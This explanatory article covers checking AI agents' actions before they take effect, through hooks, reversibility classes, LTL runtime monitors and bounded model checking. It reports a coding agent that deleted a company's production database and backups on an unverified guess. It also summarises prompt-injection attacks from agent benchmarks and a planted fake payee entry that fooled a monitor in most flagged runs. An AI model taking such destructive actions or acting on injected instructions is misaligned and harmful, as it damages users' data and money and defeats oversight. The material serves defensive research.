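# Runtime enforcement of constraints on autonomous AI actions before their effects occur

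## What does it mean to check an AI agent's action before it takes effect?

Runtime enforcement means intervening in a running system to keep its behaviour within stated constraints. In AI, that system is usually an agent, a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. It can pay an invoice, delete a directory, send an email or deploy new code. An action's effect is the change it makes to the world outside the agent. A pre-effect check tests a proposed action against the constraints before its effect occurs, and the result determines whether the action goes ahead.

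Two older techniques also check software against rules. Runtime verification examines a record of what a program has done, and model checking searches a model of the program for ways it could break them. Sometimes an action must be stopped before it happens, and neither technique does that by itself.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, according to a post by its founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in Tom's Hardware (2026). According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. When its credentials did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the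 company's cloud provider, that held production data. Nobody had to confirm the deletion, which took about nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it gave a fair review of its mistake. It had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified the guess. By then PocketOS was partway through about 30 hours of disruption. The data was recovered, but only because Railway, the provider, held copies that the customer could not reach. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite, though the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway's chief executive told Leib that restoring the data took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. A person who reads the log afterwards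 is too late to prevent such a loss, and the speed of this one was not unusual. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported a similar case in September, in which 48,000 files were gone in just over 100 seconds.

### From the model's output to the effect

A language model only produces text, and other programs carry out actions such as deleting data. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which an application's developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs, and the model writes a structured request that names one operation and fills in the arguments. This request is a tool call. The application's code reads the call, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which writes another call or a final answer. Often the operation sends a request to an outside service, such as a bank, a mail server or a cloud provider,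 and the effect occurs there.

The first good place to stop a call is therefore in the application, when the arguments are complete and nothing has run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a hook at this point, a slot where users can attach their own program. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example in which the agent proposes the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. Because the call is for the shell and the command begins with `rm`, the application runs the user's script and passes it the full command. The script finds the string `rm -rf` and returns "deny". The application then drops the call and shows the model the reason. If the script had not found that string, it would have returned no decision, and the call would still have had to pass the ordinary permission rules.

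Those rules may send a call to a person for approval. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. Asking about every call soon becomes tiresome, so the standard lets tool providers attach hints to their tools. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, these hints are meant to let an application, for example, approve a tool automatically if a trusted server has marked it read-only, but ask for confirmation if it is marked "destructive".

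A check in the application can stop only the actions that match its description of danger. The script above would have let the PocketOS deletion through, because that request was a `curl` command, which sends data to a web address, and the dangerous word in it was `volumeDelete`.

The service that receives a call is the last place to stop it. The service can refuse the credentials. The agent in the PocketOS case had found an access token on the user's machine, and according to Abdelwahab the token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. A service can also accept the request but delay its effect. Railway used to wait 48 hours before destroying the data when a customer deleted a volume from its dashboard, but it carried out deletions sent through its programming interface immediately. It has since applied the delay to both routes,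 so anyone who notices a deletion within 48 hours can still prevent the loss.

Who can stop a call also depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic's servers run web search, page fetching and a few other tools, and the application usually receives the call and its result together, after the operation has finished. In that case, only the server's operator could have stopped the call. Claude Code also has a hook that fires after a tool call succeeds. A program attached to it can record the call or begin a repair, but it runs too late to prevent the call's effects.

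### What repair can and cannot do

How useful it is to repair an action after it takes effect depends on the action. In database research, Gray (1981) divided the actions in a transaction, a group of operations that must either all take effect or leave nothing behind, into three kinds. Some, such as operations on temporary files, don't need to be undone if the transaction fails. The system can and must undo others. What Gray called "real" actions cannot be undone once they have happened.

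Compensation falls between fully undoing an action and not undoing it at all. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed it for long-running work. The work is broken into a sequence of smaller transactions, and if the sequence fails partway, further transactions are run to amend what has already happened. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, point out that compensation only has to reach a consistent state, which may differ from both the earlier state and the state that would have existed without the mistake. In their example, a customer returns goods and the shop may give a full refund or only store credit. The sale may also have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and someone has to decide what to do about both.

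In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) apply these distinctions to agents built on language models. An action is reversible if another action undoes it exactly, as deleting a newly created file does. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email or cancelling a ticket for a fee. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup. A separate class holds actions that do not change the world, such as reading a file. (They call these "idempotent", which is a little loose, since setting a switch to "on" is also idempotent but can change the switch.) They prove that if an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can fully satisfy the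 user. This follows directly from the definition, and it holds however capable the model is.

The classes are harder to apply to real tools than to define, because an action's class depends on its route and circumstances and can't be determined from the tool's name alone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist, the restoring party must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. By this standard, the PocketOS deletion was hard to recover from because Railway had to do the restoring. The same deletion made from the dashboard would have been restorable for 48 hours.

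Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 real tools, with these results:

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

More than half of the tools that change anything fall in the irreversible class, but these labels are drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance. When one researcher reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. The counts give a rough idea of the mix of tools but don't measure how often agents use each one.

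Even a successful undo can destroy later work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy removed both edits. This happened in all four versions of the file. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work, but when both edits touched the same line, it left the conflict for someone to resolve. In a database test, dropping a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also destroyed a row that someone had since added.

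The check can also consider whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo a call before it runs and scores the call's reversibility between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, a weight attached to the tool's description. A compensating action scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is the weight of what it fails to recover. If the inverse works only within some limit, such as a cancellation period, the score is *w* while the limit holds in the current state and 0 afterwards. Actions that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system score 0. The system rejects a call whose score falls below a threshold. A high score does not make an action permissible, since a refundable payment can still overdraw an account.

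### A purchasing agent, its states and its rules

A small example and a few definitions are needed to state exactly what a check tests. In the example, an agent buys office supplies using an account with a balance of 1,000. The agent can read files, pay, send messages, file receipts and wait. Other parties can debit the account, a person can give approval, and a clock ticks. The agent is subject to three rules.

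- **Rule A:** the balance never falls below zero.
- **Rule B:** after reading a confidential file, the agent sends nothing outside unless a person has approved since.
- **Rule C:** the agent files a receipt within 3 ticks of each payment.

The *state* is the set of facts the rules depend on at a given moment. Rule A depends only on the balance. Rule B depends on an earlier event, so the state needs a flag that goes up when the agent reads a confidential file and comes down when a person approves. Rule C requires a list of the payments that still lack a receipt, with the age of each in ticks. At the start, the balance is 1,000, the flag is down and the list is empty.

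An *action* moves the system from one state to the next, and each such step is a *transition*.

| Action | Made by | Change to the state |
|---|---|---|
| read a file | agent | the flag goes up if the file is confidential |
| pay *x* | agent | the balance falls by *x*; a payment of age 0 joins the list |
| send a message | agent | none, but the message is outside |
| file a receipt | agent | the payment leaves the list |
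| wait | agent | none |
| debit *x* | another party | the balance falls by *x* |
| approve | a person | the flag comes down |
| tick | the clock | every payment on the list ages by 1 |

All of this together is a *transition system*. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) defines one as a set of states, a set of action labels, and a relation that specifies which actions can lead from one state to another. The labels are divided into the agent's actions, which a check can refuse, and the environment's, which it cannot. The live transition space is the set of all transitions possible from the present state, including the environment's.

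A *trace* is the finite sequence of states and actions so far, though many tools record only one of the two. Suppose the agent pays 600, the clock ticks, another party debits 300 and the agent reads a confidential contract. The balance has gone from 1,000 to 400 to 100, the flag is up, and one payment of age 1 awaits its receipt. A *property* is a condition that each execution of the system either meets or fails. Mathematically, it is the set of executions that meet the condition. Rule A is the property that the balance is at least 0 in every state, rule B that the agent never sends while the flag is up, and rule C that no payment on the list ever reaches age 4. All three are safety properties, which means that any breach shows in some finite trace and nothing later can repair it.

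The actions differ in how far they can be undone. The agent can withdraw a wrongly filed receipt, and a supplier may refund a payment, perhaps for a fee. A message that discloses the contract cannot be taken back. Reading the contract changes nothing outside the agent, but once the agent has read it, sending a message becomes dangerous because the message could disclose what it read.

Whether an action is *admissible*, meaning that the rules permit it, depends on the state in which it would take effect. For example, a payment of 200 is fine when the account balance is 400, but it would overdraw the account if the balance had since fallen to 100. Fernandez writes admissibility as a function that takes a state and an action and returns true or false. The check itself can allow the action, refuse it, or escalate it, which suspends the action until a person or another system decides.

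### Three questions about the same system

Runtime verification uses a monitor, a program that reads a trace, to check whether the trace complied with the rules. The trace above has broken no rule so far. The explanation that Crane got from the coding agent was also about whether a past action had complied, in that case a deletion.

Model checking tests whether the purchasing model can fail by searching the executions that its transition system allows, whether or not they ever occur. The model can fail, because the balance is −100 if the agent pays 600 and another party then debits 500.

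A pre-effect check decides whether one proposed action may take effect in the present state. For example, if the account holds 100 and the flag is set, the agent may pay 50 but not 200, and it may not send a message until a person has approved.

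## What can runtime verification tell from a trace?

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study and use of techniques for "checking whether a run of a system under scrutiny satisfies or violates" a given property. In the paper, a run is everything the system ever does. Because a run may never end, a monitor works with the trace, the finite part that has happened so far.

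Mathematically, checking a trace against a rule is a word problem. Each event is a letter, a trace is a word, and a property is the set of words that the rule permits. The monitor must decide whether a given word is in that set. Model checking involves deciding whether every word that a model can produce is in the set, which is an inclusion problem. The monitor needs only the trace and the rule, so it also works on systems that nobody can model precisely, such as agents built on language models.

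A monitor can work offline, on the log of a finished run, or online, while the system is running. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues describe the trade-off in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*. An offline monitor has the whole trace, can read it backwards and does not slow the system down, but it finds a violation only after the run is over. An online monitor receives one event at a time and has to update its verdict quickly. The system either waits for the monitor to process each event (synchronous monitoring) or carries on (asynchronous monitoring), in which case the verdict may come several events late.

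Late verdicts are still useful for judging agents. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, replayed 4,464 recorded customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, which scores an agent only on the final contents of a database. The older model Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it broke a written procedure at least once on every one of those tasks. Most of the breaches were minor. In 97–99% of its successful conversations, the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the benchmark's policies forbid.

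Runtime verification, as Leucker and Schallhart define it, only detects violations. Monitors that block actions build on it, but they need more than a trace of completed events.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Researchers usually write the rules for a monitor in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for the order of events to ordinary logic:

- X *p*: *p* holds at the next step.
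- G *p*: *p* holds at this step and every later one.
- F *p*: *p* holds at this step or some later one.
- *p* U *q*: *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step until then.

Under rule B, the purchasing agent sends nothing outside after reading a confidential file unless a person has approved since. In LTL this becomes

G (read → (¬send W approve))

where "read" stands for reading a confidential file and W is a weaker form of U. The formula *p* W *q* holds if *p* U *q* does, but also if *p* simply holds forever. With U in its place, an agent that read the contract and never sent anything would break the rule merely because nobody ever gave an approval.

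Rule C, which requires a receipt within 3 ticks of each payment, is harder to write. The obvious attempt is G (pay → F receipt), but it sets no deadline, and one receipt could serve for several payments. Leucker and Schallhart point out the second problem in a rule that a program must close every file it opens, where the formula has to match each closing to its own opening. Metric temporal logic, an extension of LTL, solves the first by attaching time intervals to the operators. With both repairs, rule C is

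G (pay(*p*) → F≤3 receipt(*p*)), for every payment *p*

where F≤3 means "within 3 ticks".

### True, false or inconclusive

LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, and a monitor never has one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, get around this by considering every way in which the trace could go on. For a finite trace *u* and a formula φ, the verdict is

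- **true** if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
- **false** if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
- **inconclusive** otherwise.

They argue that using only two truth values would be misleading. While the account is in credit, "true" would be premature for rule A because the next payment might overdraw the account, and "false" would be wrong.

The definition meets two requirements that Leucker and Schallhart set for a good monitor. *Impartiality* forbids a verdict of true or false while some continuation could still lead to the opposite verdict. *Anticipation* requires the monitor to give a verdict as soon as every continuation leads to the same one. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that once a monitor meeting these requirements has output true or false, no later event can change that verdict.

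Which verdicts are possible depends on the formula.

| Formula | Meaning | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬overdrawn | the account is never overdrawn | false, inconclusive |
| F receipt | the agent files a receipt at some point | true, inconclusive |
| ¬pay U approve | a person approves, and the agent pays nothing before that | true, false, inconclusive |
| G (pay → F receipt) | a receipt eventually follows every payment | inconclusive |

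The last row is the first attempt at rule C, and no finite trace can settle it. A missing receipt may still arrive, and even if all the receipts are in, the agent may make another payment and never file one. Rules of this kind are common, so researchers have looked for ways to get useful verdicts from them. Leucker and Schallhart describe a four-verdict version that splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" when nothing is outstanding and "presumably false" when something is. Xiao and colleagues treat the end of the agent's session as final, so a receipt still missing at that point counts as a failure. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) likewise leaves such rules to an offline check of the finished trace.

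A monitor can reach a verdict sooner if it has a model of the system. The definition of Bauer and colleagues allows any sequence of events as a continuation, however implausible. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) counts only the continuations that the model permits. For example, if the model ruled out filing receipts for the next ten ticks because of maintenance, the monitor could report a violation of rule C as soon as a payment was made, without waiting for the deadline. An error in the model could make the verdict wrong.

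### From a formula to a monitor

Bauer and colleagues also give a procedure that turns any LTL formula into a monitor.

1. Take the formula φ and its negation ¬φ, and build a Büchi automaton for each. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads infinite traces and accepts those on which it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often.
2. For each state, test whether the automaton could accept any trace at all if it started there. Mark the states that pass, and use them as the accepting states of an ordinary automaton for finite traces. The automaton built from φ now accepts a finite trace if the rule can still hold, and the one built from ¬φ accepts it if the rule can still fail.
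3. Make both automata deterministic, so that each is in exactly one state at a time, run them side by side, and merge the states that behave alike.

If the automaton for φ rejects the trace, the verdict is false. If the automaton for ¬φ rejects it, the verdict is true. If both accept it, the verdict is inconclusive.

For rule B, the procedure produces a monitor with three states. The three columns on the right show the state after each event, and all other events leave the state unchanged.

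| State | Verdict | read | send | approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | inconclusive | restricted | clear | clear |
| restricted | inconclusive | restricted | violated | clear |
| violated | false | violated | violated | violated |

The first state corresponds to the flag in the purchasing example being down, and the second to the flag being up. No state has the verdict "true", because the agent could always read another file and send a message.

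In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor grows as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the formula, and for some formulas no smaller deterministic monitor exists. Bauer and colleagues avoid part of this growth by carrying out the third step while the monitor runs, so it builds only the states it needs. ContrAgent, a program by Xiao and colleagues, never builds the automata in full. After each event, it rewrites the formula into one for what remains to be satisfied, and the work per event does not grow with the length of the trace. This method loses some anticipation, because ContrAgent can report a violation later than the first event that made it certain.

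### Rules B and C on a trace

Suppose the agent reads a confidential contract and then emails it to a supplier. The monitor for rule B starts with the verdict "inconclusive". The verdict stays the same after the agent reads the contract, since the agent may still wait for approval or never send anything. It changes to "false" only when the agent sends the email.

No impartial monitor could have reached that verdict sooner from the events alone. But if the application records a tool call when the tool returns its result, "send" enters the trace after the mail server has accepted the message and the contract has gone out. A faster monitor would not have stopped the email, and neither would a synchronous one, because it would delay only the agent's next action.

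Rule C gives more warning. Suppose the agent pays 600 and files nothing.

| Event | Age of the payment | Verdict for this payment |
|---|---:|---|
| pay 600 | 0 | inconclusive |
| tick | 1 | inconclusive |
| tick | 2 | inconclusive |
| tick | 3 | inconclusive |
| tick | 4 | false |

If the agent files the receipt before the fourth tick, the verdict for this payment becomes true. The verdict for rule C as a whole is still inconclusive, because the agent may pay again and miss the next deadline. While the receipt is missing before the fourth tick, an online monitor with four verdicts would show "presumably false", so someone watching it could remind the agent. Someone who read the log the next day could only confirm that the receipt was late.

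Both examples assume that the monitor receives every fact its rule depends on. If the log includes each file's name but not whether the file is confidential, a harmless run and a leak can produce the same log. Under Bollig's version of the definition, the monitor may return true or false only if that verdict is correct for every run that would produce the same log. Missing information therefore leads to more inconclusive verdicts.

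### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this information the logs of real agents contain. They replayed published runs from three benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor, rather than running any agents themselves. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the agent reads during an ordinary task. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe.

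MonPoly checks formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, which has both time limits and variables for data such as payees. The researchers wrote five rules that all require an approval before a risky action. The risky actions are destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data outside, and operating or reconfiguring a device. With O for "at some earlier point", the first rule is

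G ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → O approved(*a*))

A script assigned tools to these classes by keywords in their names. In one STAC chain, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The script ignored the first two calls, counted the third as an approval and counted the fourth as destructive. MonPoly raised no alarm because the approval came before the deletion. In another chain, the agent exported data with no approval in the log, and MonPoly flagged it.

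| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Across the 22 models in the benchmark's published runs, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks, depending on the model. GPT-4o had only 123 benign runs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22.0% to 37.8%. MonPoly is an unlikely source of error, because an independently developed monitor and a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness flagged the same 347 STAC chains.

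The five rules raise an alarm in more than a quarter of legitimate runs, which is too many for a system that blocks. Kekatos and colleagues recommend them only for picking out runs that a person should review. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of benign runs.

The main reason is that the logs contain almost no approvals. There are none in the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 in the 483 STAC chains, and 2 in the 571 R-Judge records. Without approvals, the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" amounts to "no payment", so the monitor flags the payment of a legitimate invoice as well as a theft. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts on AgentDojo, so the replay hardly tested the temporal part of the logic.

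Better logging would not fix this in AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message per run, to set the task, and the agent then works alone to the end with no opportunity to ask for approval. STAC has several user turns per chain. The researchers found clear permission in the user messages of 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3 of them. For comparison, they examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench (the predecessor of τ²-bench), where the agent must ask the customer before changing anything. The customer gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of these runs. The researchers could have tested the five rules properly on such runs, except that τ-bench contains no attacks.

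The three attack benchmarks record the order of events but not their times, so a monitor could not check rule C on them, or any rule under which an approval expires. The researchers had to write their own logs to test such rules. In one log, an export 12 hours after the user's consent was allowed and an export 48 hours after it was a violation, and MonPoly distinguished the two. This confirms that the logic can express the rule, but does not show how often agents would break it.

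Keywords also caused some errors. The first version of the script treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Those letters also occur in `invite_user_to_slack`, so inviting someone to a chat workspace counted as approval for everything that followed. After the researchers corrected this and similar mistakes, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

The monitor did better when the logs contained the history that a rule needed. In one banking attack, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money, just as it would to pay a real invoice, but the account number appears only in the attacker's email, not among the past transactions. The researchers wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee is new. Compared with a rule that flags every transfer, it reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of benign banking runs, but it also reduced detection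 from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 benign runs, but in a pool of 700 from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

Attackers can exploit such a rule because they can write part of the history it depends on. The researchers planted one line, formatted like an account directory entry, in the material the agent reads. The monitor then accepted the attacker's account as a known payee in 94.0% of the runs it had flagged. They closed this gap by accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. After that, the planted line never worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup service could still get an account accepted.

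The replay also shows when an alarm would have come. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which is too late for a monitor that checks events after they complete. In the rest, no rule fired. The 52.4% may overstate the monitor's performance, since a legitimate part of the user's task could have triggered an early alarm. In STAC, the harmful step comes last by design, and only 11.8% of the chains set off an alarm before it. Because nobody reran the agents, the study cannot show what they would have done after an alarm.

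Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs, with rules written for its particular tasks. Their rules would have reduced the share of attacks that succeed from 18.0% to 5.3%, with 0.8% false alarms. However, the rules took the legitimate recipients for each task partly from the benchmark's own reference solution, which a real deployment would not have. On R-Judge, ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues had attributed their own 23.6% to harm that lies in the meaning of a text and leaves no trace in the sequence of tool calls. The gap suggests that general rules were also part of the problem, since Xiao and colleagues derived theirs from the benchmark's list of risks.

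Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields with every event, including the time, the recipient, an identifier for the approval, the state before and after, and whether the information came from a trusted source. They add that the fields are of little use unless the benchmark also gives a user the chance to approve.

### Several monitors behind one interface

A single monitor rarely suits every rule. A temporal formula can express that an approval must be recent, but ordinary code is better at searching a report for a password. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, which connects different kinds of monitor to the same agent. It collects events from LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and from two protocols, the Model Context Protocol for tools and Agent2Agent for delegating work to other agents. AgenticRV converts the events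 to a common format and passes each monitor only the fields it needs, in the form it requires. It then translates the verdicts into a shared vocabulary, such as "permit" and "reject", and combines them into one decision. Some events only record what has already happened. AgenticRV can prevent an operation only when the event describes a pending operation that it is holding until the monitors return their verdicts.

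The fields must be selected carefully. Ferrando proves that a monitor can be exactly right only if it can distinguish any two histories that require different answers. Even discarding irrelevant events can cause errors. If a rule requires an approval within the last six steps, dropping some steps from the trace can make an older approval appear to meet the requirement.

The main test used a fictional incident-response agent and two monitors. The first was Reelay, an existing temporal monitor, which required a recent approval and a recent backup before any destructive repair and rejected reports that the application had labelled secret. The second was a short program that checked where a report was going and whether its text contained a secret key. Ferrando scripted seven sequences containing 34 requests, 6 of them unsafe. All 6 went through with no monitor, and 2 went through with either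 monitor alone. Reelay missed a forbidden destination and a secret report with the wrong label, while the program missed an absent approval and an outdated one. Together, the monitors stopped all 6 unsafe requests and let the 28 safe ones pass.

In a second test, the events came from two sources, with approvals recorded in LangGraph and reports sent through the Model Context Protocol. Reelay made every decision correctly when it received both sets of events and a label identifying each event's incident. Without the labels, it accepted an approval for one incident as permission to send a report on another. Without the LangGraph events, it received no approvals and blocked both legitimate reports.

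Ferrando also describes a problem with using permanent verdicts to control an agent. Suppose a monitor checks that the agent never *requests* an unapproved repair. After one such request, the verdict is permanently false, even if the system refused the request and no repair took place. A system that blocks whenever the verdict is false would then refuse every later request, including approved ones. In the tests, Reelay therefore checked only whether the current request was acceptable given the history, so the agent could still publish a harmless report after the system had rejected a secret one.

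Ferrando checked that Reelay applied its formula correctly by comparing it with a separately written program on every sequence of up to four events. The two agreed on all 5,910 verdicts. One monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call and eight added about 0.9, but the monitors in that measurement returned a verdict immediately, without analysing anything.

The tests show that two very different monitors can control one agent through the same interface, but not how well this would protect a real agent. Ferrando chose both the rules and the unsafe requests, the effects existed only in the computer's memory, and the requests came one at a time. A language model chose the actions in only four runs, one for each scenario.

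## What can model checking prove about executions up to a bound?

Model checking covers every execution of a model, whereas a monitor checks a single trace. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) assumes that the model has finitely many states, some of them marked as initial. The purchasing agent's transition system meets this condition if its amounts can take only finitely many values.

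To check a rule about single states, such as rule A (the balance never falls below zero), a model checker can visit every state reachable from the start and test the balance in each. Rules about the order of events also need an automaton. The standard method is to negate the rule's temporal-logic formula and build an automaton that accepts exactly the executions that break the rule. The model checker runs the model and the automaton side by side, so each state of the combined system pairs a model state with an automaton state. If the combined system has no accepting execution, the model obeys the rule. Otherwise, the model checker prints an accepting execution as a counterexample.

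The three-state monitor for rule B can serve as this automaton, with "violated" as its accepting state. The search reaches that state in two steps and returns the counterexample "read, send". If the application in the model blocked sends while the flag was up, the search would run out of new pairs without reaching "violated", which would prove that rule B holds for executions of any length.

A model checker can also settle some rules that a monitor cannot, such as the rule that a receipt eventually follows every payment. In a finite model, an endless execution can take the form of a loop. For example, waiting after a payment leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can wait forever without filing a receipt. The path to this loop, plus the loop itself, is a complete counterexample to the rule.

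### How the number of states grows

The search always ends because the model is finite, but it can take far too long. The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system's description, a problem known as state explosion. Biere and colleagues give the example of an *n*-bit counter, which takes roughly *n* components to build but has 2ⁿ states.

The purchasing agent has the same problem. Suppose rule C has to cover ten named invoices. Each can be in one of six conditions: unpaid, paid with its receipt on file, or paid and awaiting a receipt at age 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each added invoice multiplies the number of combinations by six, so ten invoices have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, before counting the balance or the flag.

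Early model checkers listed the states one by one and could handle a few million. Later ones represented whole sets of states as Boolean functions, stored in graphs called binary decision diagrams, and could handle some systems with 10²⁰ states. But the diagrams can grow exponentially, until the computer runs out of memory.

Model checking of agents built on language models is still limited to small systems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and put the size of the verified systems at 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies showed model checking on tasks as long as those in SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark where a plan may involve hundreds of actions.

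### Unrolling the model *k* times

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced a different approach in 1999. Bounded model checking looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps, *k*, and turns the search into a single logical formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

The variables s₀ to sₖ stand for the states at successive steps. I(s₀) means that s₀ is an initial state. The *k* copies of the transition relation T mean that each later state follows from the one before. The last part means that the property P fails in at least one of these states.

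A satisfiability solver is a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. Any values it finds describe a counterexample state by state. If it proves that there are none, no execution of the model breaks the rule within *k* steps, and the user can raise *k* by one and try again. A counterexample found this way is as short as possible, which makes it easier to understand.

The solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. For example, if the formula requires both "not *x*, or *y*" and "not *x*, or not *y*", setting *x* to true would force *y* to be both true and false, so *x* must be false. The solver records the cause of each contradiction as a new condition, and one such condition can rule out a huge number of combinations without the solver having to try each one.

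Basic solvers handle only true and false, so they represent a balance with one variable per bit. Solvers for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) also accept integers and arithmetic. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies SMT solvers to add-on skills for agents. It explains that fixing a bound makes the problem finite, whereas the unbounded question is in general undecidable for programs that loop or branch, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it.

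The formula above is enough for safety properties. To find a violation that requires an infinite execution, such as a receipt that never arrives, Biere and colleagues add the condition that the last state leads back to itself or an earlier state.

The method soon proved useful for finding bugs in hardware. A solver called Chaff solved every case in a set of 13 IBM designs with known bugs, at bounds between 5 and 38 steps, and took just over six minutes on the slowest. IBM's model checker, which used decision diagrams, failed on three of the designs even in the better of two configurations. The advantage shrank as the bugs got deeper. In 2003, the method usually could not find bugs beyond 80 steps in a reasonable time, although engineers at Compaq reached 144 steps on one processor.

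### Four payments of 300

Suppose a developer forgets to include a balance check. In the resulting model, the account starts at 1,000, nobody else debits it, and at each step the agent may pay any whole amount from 1 to 300. With *b* for the balance and *x* for a payment, the formula for rule A at bound 3 combines these conditions:

- b₀ = 1,000
- b₁ = b₀ − x₁, b₂ = b₁ − x₂ and b₃ = b₂ − x₃, with each *x* between 1 and 300
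- b₀ < 0 or b₁ < 0 or b₂ < 0 or b₃ < 0

No values satisfy all three lines, because three payments total at most 900 and leave at least 100. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", which proves rule A for all 27 million possible sequences of three payments.

At bound 4, the formula gains a fourth payment and a fifth balance, and it now has a solution.

| Step | Payment | Balance |
|---:|---:|---:|
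| 0 | | 1,000 |
| 1 | 300 | 700 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 |
| 3 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | −200 |

The solver might instead return four payments of 251, which leave −4, since any violation will do.

The result at bound 3 was correct, but it did not cover a fourth payment. The bound counts steps as the model defines them. If the agent had to look up an invoice before each payment, and the model counted the lookup as a step, the same fault would not appear until bound 8.

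### When a bound is large enough

For every finite model and property, there is a bound at which finding no violation proves that the property holds. Biere and colleagues call this bound the *completeness threshold*. For a property that must hold in every state, the threshold is the *reachability diameter*, the smallest number of steps that is enough to reach any reachable state.

Suppose the developer repairs the model so that a payment can't exceed the balance. The balance now stays between 0 and 1,000, and the agent can reach any of these values within four payments. Reaching 0 takes all four, of 300, 300, 300 and 100. The diameter is therefore 4, and a check at bound 4 that finds no violation proves rule A for executions of any length.

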